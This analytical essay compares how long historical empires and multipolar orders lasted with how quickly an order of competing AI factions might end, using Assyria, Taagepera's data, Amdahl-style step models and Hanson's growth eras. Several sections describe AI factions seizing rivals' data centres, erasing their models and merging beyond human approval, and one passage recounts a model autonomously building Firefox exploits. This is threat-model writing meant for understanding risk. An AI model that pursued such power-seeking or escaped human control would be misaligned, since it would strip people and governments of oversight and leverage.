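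Tiglath-pileser III seized the throne in 745 and changed how Assyria held its conquests. Ashurnasirpal had mostly left local rulers in place and made them pay tribute, so they could stop paying whenever Assyria was weak. Shalmaneser had turned some of their kingdoms into provinces. Tiglath-pileser made provinces systematically, and he moved rebellious peoples to distant regions so they could not easily join forces. He took Arpad in northern Syria after a three-year siege, annexed Damascus in 732 and became king of Babylon in 729.

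Assyria also recovered much faster from later crises than from the revolt of 827, after which it took about 80 years to regain its dominance. In 722 a rebellion overthrew Shalmaneser V, Babylonia broke away, and Hamath, Damascus and Samaria soon revolted, but Assyria was dominant again by 710. When Sargon II died fighting in 705, Babylonia rebelled again, but his son soon put down the revolt and Assyria stayed dominant. The provinces were probably the main reason for these faster recoveries, though Sargon was also a good general and Urartu, Assyria's main northern rival, was much weaker than it had been.

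### Governing and succession

An Assyrian army could march to the Mediterranean and back in one season, but establishing the king's permanent authority there took several reigns. Karen Radner's chapter in *Official Epistolography and the Language(s) of Power* (Procházka, Reinfandt and Tost, 2015) describes how Assyria eventually did it. By Sargon's reign, Assyria had more than seventy provinces. About 120 governors and envoys represented the king, who chose them for merit rather than family. Many were eunuchs, who had given up their family ties and could not found dynasties.

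The Assyrian king and his governors kept in touch through a relay post, in which each rider handed the letter to another with fresh mules. A letter from the region of modern Adana, about 700 kilometres away, took around five days to reach the Assyrian heartland. Nothing in the region was faster until the telegraph arrived in 1865. But governors wrote to the king mainly about unexpected problems and otherwise used their own judgement, which saved him far more time than a faster post could have.

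Conquests without such an administration often lasted only as long as the conqueror. Palmisano gives the example of Shamshi-Adad I, who united Upper Mesopotamia from about 1809 to 1776 BC. His kingdom depended on his charisma and skill as a commander, and it fell apart soon after he died.

Even a strong administration could not make successions safe. Of the ten changes of king in Assyria between 859 and 705, five brought a coup, a civil war or a revolt by subjects. Rome had similar trouble for much longer. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) reports that most Roman emperors died by assassination, by suicide or in battle. The empire still lasted for centuries, so a state could survive a violent succession if its army and tax system kept working.

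Large states could lose or gain a great deal of territory in the years after a ruler died. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997), which measures states' areas on historical maps, puts Timur's Central Asian empire at 4.4 million square kilometres when he died in 1405 and 2.7 million ten years later. The early Islamic state covered 2.1 million when Muhammad died in 632, and his successors had tripled that by 655.

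### How long empires grew and lasted

Taagepera defines an empire's *rise time* as the time it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its stable maximum area, and its *duration* as the time it spent above half that maximum. Among 78 large states that had ended, the median duration was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. He found no trend towards longer or shorter durations over 5,000 years.

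States that grew slowly tended to last somewhat longer. If *R* is the rise time in years, the average duration *D* was roughly

*D* = 25√*R*

By this formula, an empire that grew for 16 years would last 100, and one that grew for 64 would last 200, but the correlation is weak. The later chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* also finds no change in durations over five millennia. It puts the typical duration at 180 years for the very largest empires and 100 when lesser but still major states are included.

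These figures are rough. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that they rely on scholarship from the 1970s and earlier and notes that Turchin and colleagues later added eight empires Taagepera missed.

One recent model attributes the decline of empires to the growing cost of running them. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe an empire's growth rate as

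growth rate = *r*(1 − *e*^(α*t*))

Here *t* is the number of years after the empire's peak, and is negative before it. The drive to expand, *r*, stays constant, while the burden of administration grows at a rate of α per year. The empire grows until the burden equals the drive, then shrinks. In the best fit for Britain, the burden grows at about 7% a year. This is close to the growth rate of Britain's Colonial Service, which went from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

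The curve fits fourteen empires, but it is flexible. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data and removed some sudden losses of territory before fitting it. They measured the burden differently in each case they checked: officials for Britain, state spending for Qing China, and the square root of economic output for Nazi Germany. The German measure grew by about 3% a year, or less than a fifth over five years. Allied armies are a much better explanation for the end of Hitler's empire. The model is more plausible for empires that lasted long enough for the burden to build up.

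### Did faster messages speed up consolidation?

The arrival of the telegraph can help test whether durations shrink in proportion to speed. *Empires* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) groups 98 major empires by era: 20 from the age of runners, 66 from the age of riders, and 12 from the age of steam and electricity, which began around 1800. The telegraph cut the time for many long-distance messages from weeks to hours, making them at least a hundred times faster. If this had made empires grow a hundred times faster too, one like the Mongols' would have taken about five months to grow instead of forty years.

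The table below compares two empires that predate the telegraph with two that used it. The times come from interpolating between the dated areas in Taagepera's 1997 article, except Britain's duration, which comes from the chapter *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*.

| Empire | Fastest messages | Peak area (million km²) | Rise time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Caliphate | Horse | 11.1 | 65 years | 185 years |
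| Mongol | Horse | 24.0 | 40 years | 85 years |
| British | Sail, then steam and telegraph | 35.5 | 105 years | 110 years |
| French, after 1830 | Steam and telegraph | 11.5 | 35 years | 70 years |

France's empire took slightly less time to grow than the Mongols', but reached less than half the size. Between 1206 and 1227, the Mongols added about 450,000 square kilometres a year on horseback. France added about 370,000 a year between 1880 and 1895, its fastest period, when it had steamships, telegraphs and modern rifles. Four empires are too few to establish an average, but a hundredfold acceleration in growth would be hard to miss even in a sample this small.

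Faster messages had a clearer effect on the size of empires. *More People, Fewer States*, the book that contains these chapters, links three large increases in size to runners, riders and engineers, and says that rulers' skill at delegating also mattered. Rulers seem to have used faster messages mainly to govern more distant places, rather than to conquer the same area sooner.

The number of great powers did not necessarily fall as empires grew larger. Chase-Dunn and Inoue found no long-term trend in the concentration of power within the state systems they studied, even though the largest states in East Asia and the Near East grew substantially.

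Taagepera also measured how far the whole world had consolidated. His *effective number* of states is

*N* = *A*² / (*A*₁² + *A*₂² + … )

where *A* is the world's land area outside Antarctica and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If two equal states divided all the land, *N* would be 2. Over five thousand years, *N* fell by half about every 365 years on average. His trend line gives about 33 for 1925, but the actual number was only 9, the lowest ever. By 1995 it had risen to 24, fairly close to the 29 on the trend line. The age of the telegraph thus brought a burst of consolidation, most of which decolonisation reversed within seventy years.

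Wars among the great powers show a similar pattern. Campaigns became faster. Germany, for example, defeated France in about six weeks in 1940. But the three wars that Wallerstein thinks decided who would lead lasted 30 years, 23 years and, counting the two world wars as one, 31 years. The armies had telephones, radios and aircraft only in the last of these.

### What else changed

Other changes could have hidden a real acceleration. After 1945, nuclear weapons made it close to suicidal for one great power to try to conquer another. The United Nations Charter prohibited conquest, and Fazal found that states have rarely disappeared since then. Nationalism had already made conquered peoples harder to govern, because they thought of themselves as nations.

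The fairest period for the test is therefore about 1870 to 1945, when states had railways and telegraphs but almost none of these weapons, and rules against conquest were weaker. Overseas empires expanded quickly in those years, often against states with far fewer modern weapons. In Europe, where the great powers had similar technology, Germany's two bids for dominance failed.

Nationalism is harder to treat as a separate influence, because faster communication helped spread it. Newspapers and radio carried the ideas of independence movements as well as government orders. A technology that helps rulers act faster can also help people organize against them, so its net effect on consolidation may be small or negative.

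There is strong evidence against the idea that faster messages alone shorten multipolar orders in proportion to the gain in speed. There is much less evidence about faster thinking, because the telegraph delivered a dispatch within hours but ministers still read it, argued about it and slept before replying.

### What each step depends on

Succession is the step most closely tied to human lifetimes. The ten Assyrian kings from Ashurnasirpal to Sargon ruled for 18 years on average. The telegraph could carry news of a king's death to a province sooner, but it did not make kings live longer or their heirs more capable. Governing conquered people also depends partly on lifetimes, because officials have to grow up and train, and subjects who remember independence may try to regain it.

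Raising arms, moving armies and winning wars depend mainly on physical production. The United States ordered a huge naval expansion in July 1940, but most of the new aircraft carriers did not join the fleet until 1943 or later. Even the Assyrian post had a physical limit, since mules take years longer to mature than horses or donkeys. Railways and factories shortened these steps, but armies also grew, and defeating them took more weapons and supplies.

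Learning what rivals are doing and deciding how to respond depend most on thinking and communication. So does much of everyday government, such as keeping tax records and sending orders. But faster messages removed only part of the delay in forming alliances. In 1914, a general European war began within a week of Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, because most of the great powers' alliances already existed. Before the Second World War, they had no such coalition ready. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all at war with Germany until December 1941. Their governments could telephone one another throughout those years, but for most of that time they disagreed about whom to fear and who should bear the burden of fighting.

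## Which of these steps AI would speed up

AI would probably speed up planning and argument far more than construction or transport, so we cannot estimate how long a multipolar order among AIs would last by dividing a historical duration by a single speedup factor. "Multipolar" still means three or more great powers or, for AI, three or more factions of comparable strength.

### Adding up the steps

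If each step has to finish before the next begins, the total time is

*T* = *t*₁/*k*₁ + *t*₂/*k*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*k*ₙ

where each *t* is the time a step takes among people and each *k* is how many times faster AI does it. The slowest remaining step therefore matters most. The numbers below are invented. They divide a thirty-year order into four steps and apply two sets of speed factors.

| Step | Time among people | First speed factor | Resulting time | Second speed factor | Resulting time |
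|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 years | 1,000 | 2 days | 1,000 | 2 days |
| Movement | 5 years | 10 | 6 months | 50 | 5 weeks |
| Production | 10 years | 5 | 2 years | 50 | 10 weeks |
| Governing | 10 years | 2 | 5 years | 50 | 10 weeks |
| Total | 30 years | | 7.5 years | | 6 months |

With the first set of factors, AI cuts five years of planning to about two days, but the order still lasts seven and a half years, two-thirds of which is spent governing. Planning a million times faster instead of a thousand would save less than two more days. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law: once one part of a job runs very fast, the total time depends almost entirely on the other parts.

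To bring the total down to six months, AI would also have to do everything except planning about 50 times faster. Alternatively, with the first set of factors, a faction that skipped production and governing would need only two days of planning and six months of movement. It could skip them if it won with the equipment it already had and could use captured equipment immediately. Whether an AI order lasts months or years may therefore depend more on whether a conqueror would need factories than on how fast they could run.

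The formula is only a rough guide. The historical steps overlapped, so *t* should include only the time when everything else was waiting for that step. Speeding up a step can also lead people to do more of it. If factories ran five times faster but every faction wanted five times as many weapons before attacking, production would take as long as before.

### Planning, bargaining, copying and hacking

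For AI factions, the steps would look somewhat different from those of ancient kings.

| Step | Digital or physical | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Digital | Finding out whether earlier moves worked |
| Bargaining | Digital | Human approval, where an agreement needs it |
| Copying skilled agents | Digital | Getting chips to run them on |
| Cyber operations | Digital | Reaching machines with no network connection |
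| Building chips, power plants and robots | Physical | Construction, machine tools and delivery |
| Taking over a rival's systems | Both | Seizing buildings and keeping the power on |

AI is already good at some kinds of planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best models could barely win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at first, but half a year later they won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty. AI has also produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. But when Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, it concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs. A campaign against a rival also lacks the fixed rules and clear test of success that games and proofs have, and planners would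 often have to wait for news of how their last move had gone.

Bargaining could speed up just as much, since two AI factions could exchange thousands of offers in the time a human envoy needs to prepare for a trip. But faster talks help settle a dispute only when the parties lack arguments rather than evidence. A faction that wants to know whether a rival's new data centre works has to wait until it is built. If a parliament must approve the agreement, that step would take about as long as it does now, a speed factor of about 1.

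Copying AI agents removes one of the slowest parts of building up a state. Prussia needed decades to train its reserves, but a faction could copy a trained agent as soon as it had a chip to run it on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they all run on cheap models.

The limit then becomes the number and quality of the chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew much more than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Even so, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A faction that suddenly wanted a million more agents would probably have to take chips from some other use.

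Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment that is the clearest recent example of a fast cyber operation. Developers often publish security fixes before users' computers receive them. Epoch's researchers gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run). The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox, without human help, for about $1,000 each.

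The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, and they worked in an offline test environment. Stealing files through a browser is also much easier than taking control of a well-guarded data centre and keeping it. Defenders can use AI too, for example to test and release fixes sooner, so conquest may not get faster even if hacking does.

### Chips, power plants and robots

At first, AI would speed up the physical steps much less. A chip factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to figures from Exyte, a company that designs and builds them (Tom's Hardware, *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*). Building takes longer in the United States because permits are slower and builders do not work around the clock. AI and robots could presumably reduce both delays, but Taiwan already avoids much of them and still needs about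 19 months.

Power equipment can take even longer. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive says delivery times for gas turbines have stretched to five years. Much of that wait is presumably a queue, so a faction with enough money or political support could move to the front. It would then take turbines from other buyers, and total supply would grow only as manufacturers expanded.

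Computing power has grown much faster. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity of the largest single AI data centre has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The amount of new capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Bogaart and colleagues estimate that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The industry has grown this fast by drawing power, buildings and machinery from a much larger economy, and it cannot grow faster than that economy indefinitely.

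*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the wider economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Such an AI could also control robots, so factories would no longer need workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes no other new technology.

The estimate starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then calculates the fastest the whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years.

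Today's economy takes decades to double because workers are limited. Extra factories would have no one to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could staff new factories, reinvesting even half of all output would double production every 20 months.

The start would be slower, because autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

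The growth rate could be higher than Binder's estimate, because the 2017 production methods suit human workers and AI would find better ones. It could also be lower, because an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double at today's costs, and a shortage of one component, such as turbines, could delay everything that depends on it. The estimate's largest assumption is that AI can do all human cognitive work, and Binder does not think current systems are close to that.

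If Binder is roughly right, industry would grow a few tens of times faster than it does now, but only after several years of slower growth. An AI order that ended within six months would end before most of this growth, so the winner would have to fight with chips, power plants and weapons that already existed or that existing factories could make quickly.

### Why a speed gap matters more than speed

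If AI made every step 100 times faster for every faction, no faction would gain an advantage over the others. The same alliances would form, the same wars would follow, and the same faction would win, but people hoping to bargain with the factions would have less time to do so.

Unequal growth changes who wins, but a modest difference in growth rates takes years to produce a decisive advantage. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If two companies started with equal spending and grew at these rates, the faster one would be spending twice as much as the other after nearly two and a half years, and ten times as much after eight. By then the faster company would be spending about 65,000 times as much as it did at the start, so growth would have to slow long before that.

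A head start can make factions unequal faster. Suppose one faction starts doubling its strength every *D* months, and an equally strong rival starts doing the same *L* months later. If the rival does not grow before then, the leader will be 2^(*L*/*D*) times as strong when the rival starts. In Binder's example, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year leaves the leader with four times the production.

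| Time to double | Leader's advantage after 3 months | Leader's advantage after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The first two rows use doubling times close to the estimates for automated industry and for AI chips, and in both rows two followers together would still be stronger than the leader. In the bottom row, even three followers together would be far weaker than the leader.

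Once both factions double at the same rate, the ratio between them stops changing. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to keep widening once AI takes over AI research, which requires the leader's growth to keep accelerating. But faster thinking would speed up only part of that research, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips and training a new model can take months.

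### How far apart developers are now

Late in 2026, the leading AI developers are only months apart by most measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown since only because no better open model has appeared.

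Other measurements give similar results, though open models are further behind in hacking.

| Measurement | How far the best open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Overall, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| Overall, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

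The overall figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry. These two sources used different tests and models, so the last two rows do not show that the gap widened during 2026.

The leading closed developers are even closer together. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch's overall index, and Google's best was a few points behind. Anthropic's next model, released on 9 November, beat the previous record by five points. In the first months of 2026, eight points on the index corresponded to about four months of progress, so five points would be roughly ten weeks.

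These lags may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Test scores also don't account for hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A group with an excellent open model but a seventh as many chips as the leader could run far fewer copies.

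Small differences in benchmark scores, and how soon a competitor catches up, don't measure how quickly one developer could overpower another. Evidence of that would have to come from attempts to seize and hold a rival's computers.

### What could make an AI order last

Nuclear weapons could deter attacks on AI factions, as they have deterred attacks between great powers since 1945. Even a winning faction could lose most of the data centres and power stations it ran on, because they are large, fixed targets. But states own the nuclear weapons, so a faction would be protected only if a nuclear-armed state sided with it or it gained control of some weapons itself.

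Adherents of the dominance doctrine doubt that nuclear deterrence would hold. According to Amadori and colleagues, these adherents expect AI to enable cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, better sensors for finding its missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each missile. On Binder's figures, building the factories needed to make the interceptors would probably take years. A cyberattack could come much sooner, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real weapons. If even a few of the rival's warheads still worked, the attack would be a disaster for both sides, so deterrence could survive even if a first strike would probably succeed.

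AI hardware would be harder to seize in one operation if it were spread among many owners and countries, but its ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the world's supply is also in the United States, so it would be at stake in any struggle for control of that country.

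AI factions might also be able to verify one another's promises, which would make deceptions like Qin's offer of land to Chu harder. Two factions could at least count each other's largest data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much power. The largest known one has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. The factions might also build an inspector together to examine each other's models, though nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. If someone could, coalitions might form earlier and hold together better than those that failed against Qin and Assyria.

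An AI faction would not have a ruler who grows old and dies, so it could avoid the succession crises that broke up many empires. This could help each faction survive and so prolong the multipolar order. But if one faction came to dominate, it might never have the kind of civil war that restored multipolarity in the ancient Near East.

A faction could still have something like a succession whenever it replaced its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026. If a new model had different goals from the old one, the faction could split or change sides, and its treaties might not last.

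### What could end it sooner

Factions could merge more easily as they became better at verifying each other's promises. A war would destroy chips and power plants that both sides wanted, so each might do better by accepting a joint goal that weighted each side's aims by its strength. In the formula, a merger would replace most of the movement, production and governing with bargaining, which is probably one of the steps AI would speed up most.

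The thirteen American states took about three years to merge, but AI factions might need only days if people did not have to approve the terms. The factions could also fail to agree. One that expected to be much stronger next month would have a reason to wait, and two that each expected to win a war would both demand the larger share. If two of three factions did merge, the third could suddenly face a much stronger opponent, and human governments that had been playing the three off against one another could lose their leverage even without a war.

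Conquest could also add to the conqueror's strength much sooner than it did for ancient kings. Unlike an Assyrian province, a captured data centre has no subjects who remember independence. The conqueror could erase the old models and run its own, possibly on the same day, and use the extra capacity in its next attack. Each victory would then speed up the next, as Bayinnaung's did, but with almost no pause between campaigns.

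The defenders could try to prevent this by cutting the power, destroying the chips or locking them so that they ran only approved software. Different types of chip also need different software, but adapting it is mostly digital work that AI could do quickly. A defeated faction could keep copies of its models on ordinary computers elsewhere and start again if it found enough chips.

Captured hardware also needs people, at least until robots can do the work. Technicians maintain the data centres, power companies supply the electricity, and chipmakers supply replacement chips. If those people refused to cooperate, the conqueror would have to persuade, pay or coerce them, and governing would again be one of the slow steps.

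## Subjective time and calendar time

Suppose a multipolar AI order, meaning one with three or more factions of comparable strength, lasted eighteen months. That would be brief for the people living alongside it, but its factions might think and negotiate as much in that time as human states do in centuries.

### Four clocks

We can measure how long a multipolar order lasts in at least four units. Calendar years are the familiar one. *Subjective years* measure how much thinking a single mind does. *Moves* are actions that the other factions have to answer, such as a treaty, an attack or a change of sides. *Economic doublings* are doublings of total output.

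The table shows how long one hypothetical order would last on each of the four clocks. The speeds are made up, though the doubling time is close to Binder's estimate for an automated economy.

| Clock | Pace among people | Pace in the imagined order | Reading after 18 months | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 a year | 1 a year | 1.5 | 18 months |
| Subjective years | 1 a year | 1,000 a year | 1,500 | 1,500 years |
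| Moves | 1 a year | 100 a year | 150 | 150 years |
| Economic doublings | 1 every 15 years | 1 a year | 1.5 | About 22 years |

Each faction acts more slowly than it can think because it has to wait for the others. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calculates that minds running 1,000 times faster than people could meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of one another, because over longer distances the signal delay would exceed their reaction time.

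Subjective years are the hardest of the four to measure. According to Hanson, the cost of running a simulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so the same hardware could run one mind at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 minds at human speed. In one calendar year, the fast mind would live through 1,000 subjective years, and each of the human-speed minds would live through one.

Even a single AI system has no fixed speed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that response speed depends on the task, the hardware, the network and the system's way of thinking. Today's systems also may not experience continuous time. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang (2026) tested 150 people and two kinds of AI on a cooperative card game in which players can signal only by how long they wait. People adapted efficiently to their partners during the game, but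 none of the AI models seemed to. A "subjective year" for such systems is best read as an amount of processing.

### Hanson's growth eras

The best-known argument that a whole era could fit into a year or two is Hanson's, which is based on counting economic doublings. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models two million years of world output as a series of eras. In each era, output doubles at a steady pace until a much faster kind of growth takes over. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era.

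| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The model dates industry's dominance so late because it treats the industrial revolution as a long, gradual transition. This gradual transition also explains why the world economy was still doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

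The forecast assumes that the next era will speed up growth as much as earlier ones did, so that output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and that it will last for a similar number of doublings. Its length in calendar time is then the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. In his book, Hanson uses a rounder doubling time of one month. At that rate, ten to sixteen doublings would take ten to sixteen months, which fits his estimate that the era would last "a year or two".

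Hanson expects brain emulations, or *ems*, to bring about this faster growth. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and behave like that person. His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* attributes the growth to the same mechanism as Binder's estimate, in which factories make workers as well as machines. Factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, so Hanson thinks the whole economy could grow at that pace. With Binder's doubling time of about a year, ten doublings would take about ten years.

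Hanson calls it a myth that growth would be much faster just because ems can run faster than people. Subjective time and economic growth can therefore speed up by very different amounts. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimates that a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a person and live through roughly a century while the economy doubled once. He expects ems to need to retire after about a subjective century. At that speed, an era of one or two calendar years would contain 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years.

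Some readers objected that more advanced AI would follow within hours of the first ems, leaving no em era worth studying. Hanson replied that the remaining progress should be measured in doublings of the economy. He thought ordinary AI might be about ten doublings away from human level when ems arrived. An economy that doubled monthly would get there in ten months, far sooner than today's economy would. But ems would experience at least ten subjective centuries in those months, enough for a great deal of social change.

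His expected order of events now looks wrong, since ordinary AI has advanced much faster than he expected and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the growth argument applies to any machines that could replace nearly all human workers, not only to ems.

The same era would be over almost at once for a very slow mind. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports Hanson's estimate of the speed below which slowing an em further would save little money. His middle figure is a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, a thousand calendar years would seem to last about three seconds.

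### Too few eras

The forecast rests on very little data. Only two of the 54 points in Hanson's series are earlier than 10,000 BC, so those population estimates cover nearly all of the hunting era. For most of history, the output figures are derived from population, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence.

The number of eras also depends on the model. Hanson's second model fits the data almost as well as his first, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It adds an era between farming and modern industry, with a doubling time of 58 years and only 3.2 doublings. Based on its figures, the next era's doubling time could be between 0.05 and 4 years. If that era lasted 3.2 to 8.7 doublings, it would take between two months and 35 years.

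The estimate also depends on the starting doubling time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits only the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model. With 15 years as the starting point, ten doublings would take seven months to two and a half years.

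Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. The model with the extra era predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The one he prefers predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it placed the industrial transition forty years later. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting dates than growth rates. His preferred model also implied that if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next era would begin in 1976 or 1996, but it had not begun by either date.

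Brian Holtz objects on LessWrong (*All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*) that two transitions are too few to reveal a law. Ege Erdil replies that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. This is a fair defence of making a rough estimate, but not of treating it as precise. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the more basic doubt that the record may show continuous acceleration instead of separate eras, which would leave no typical number of doublings per era to use in a forecast.

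Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, is harsher. In a 2016 review on Econlib, he says the pattern of past eras is negligible evidence compared with the fact that almost all fantastic claims are false. He thinks zoning rules, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks would prevent monthly doublings, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same case before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. That shows large jumps are possible, but gives no reason to expect the next one to be of similar size.

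Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* is more cautious. It accepts that specific models of long-run growth may deserve little trust, but argues that growth has clearly sped up over history, and that this is enough reason to give another jump some probability.

Even if Hanson is right about growth, an economic era can contain many multipolar orders, as the farming era did. Multipolar runs in the Near Eastern list averaged 36 years, 4% of the time the economy took to double at farming's pace. Europe's order of five great powers lasted from about 1730 to 1914, or between three and four doublings at the rates in Hanson's second model. It was about five times as long as the Near Eastern average in years but roughly ninety times as long in doublings. If the pace of economic growth determined how long political orders last, the gap should have been smaller in doublings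 than in years. Taagepera's finding that empires lasted about as long after the industrial revolution as before it also counts against this idea.

### Risk per year or risk per move

A rough estimate based on political history can instead start from Wilkinson's Near Eastern list, in which the power structure changes in 31% of ten-year steps. These changes include any shift in the number or standing of the great powers, not only the end of multipolarity.

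Suppose that all of this risk came from moves, and that the ancient kings made one important move a month. A decade then held 120 moves. For the total risk to reach 31%, each move needed a chance of only about 0.3% of changing the structure:

1 − (1 − 0.0031)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.31

If AI factions moved 100 times faster, they would make 120 moves in about five weeks instead of ten years, and the same 31% risk would build up in that time. This result does not depend on the assumption of one move a month. With ten moves a month, each would carry about a tenth of the risk, so the total would still reach 31% in five weeks. Over a full year, the chance of at least one change would be about 98%.

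If the risk came from harvests, factories or lifetimes, faster moves would make no difference. The risk would still take ten years to reach 31%, and would be about 0.4% over five weeks.

The truth is probably a mixture. If a share *f* of the risk comes from moves and AI makes moves *k* times faster, the time in years needed to reach 31% is

*T* = 10 / (1 − *f* + *fk*)

With *k* = 100, this gives:

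| Share of the risk that comes from moves | Time to reach a 31% risk |
|---|---|
| All | 5 weeks |
| Half | 10 weeks |
| A tenth | 11 months |
| A hundredth | 5 years |
| None | 10 years |

Even a small share therefore matters a great deal. When an outcome needs several steps in a row, the slowest step largely sets the total time. But when any one of several dangers could cause the outcome by itself, the fastest-growing danger matters most. A merger that two factions could agree to in an afternoon is a fast-growing danger, but a declaration of war is not if the attacker must first spend two years building factories.

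History gives only indirect evidence about the size of *f*, because the pace of moves, harvests and reigns stayed roughly constant. Assyrian kings usually campaigned once a year and ruled for about 18 years, so the historical record would look similar whether the risk came with each campaign or with each reign. The years from 820 to 750 BC still suggest that most moves carried little risk. Assyria invaded Babylonia four times, Damascus subdued Israel and Judah, and Urartu expanded on several sides, but Wilkinson codes the system as multipolar throughout. By contrast, the changes at 820, 740 and 720 BC all followed struggles for the Assyrian throne.

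This is some reason to link much of the ancient risk to rulers' deaths and struggles for the throne, which faster negotiation would not bring on sooner. But AI factions might have few such crises and face other dangers instead, so this does not settle the question for them.

The calculation also assumes that the risk of an order ending stays constant. Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that civilisations seem to have a kind of half-life, in that their risk of collapse doesn't rise as they age. Near Eastern multipolar orders fit this pattern less well, since half had ended by the next coded date while a few lasted for generations. A new AI order might therefore face more risk in its first five weeks than the calculation implies, and less later.

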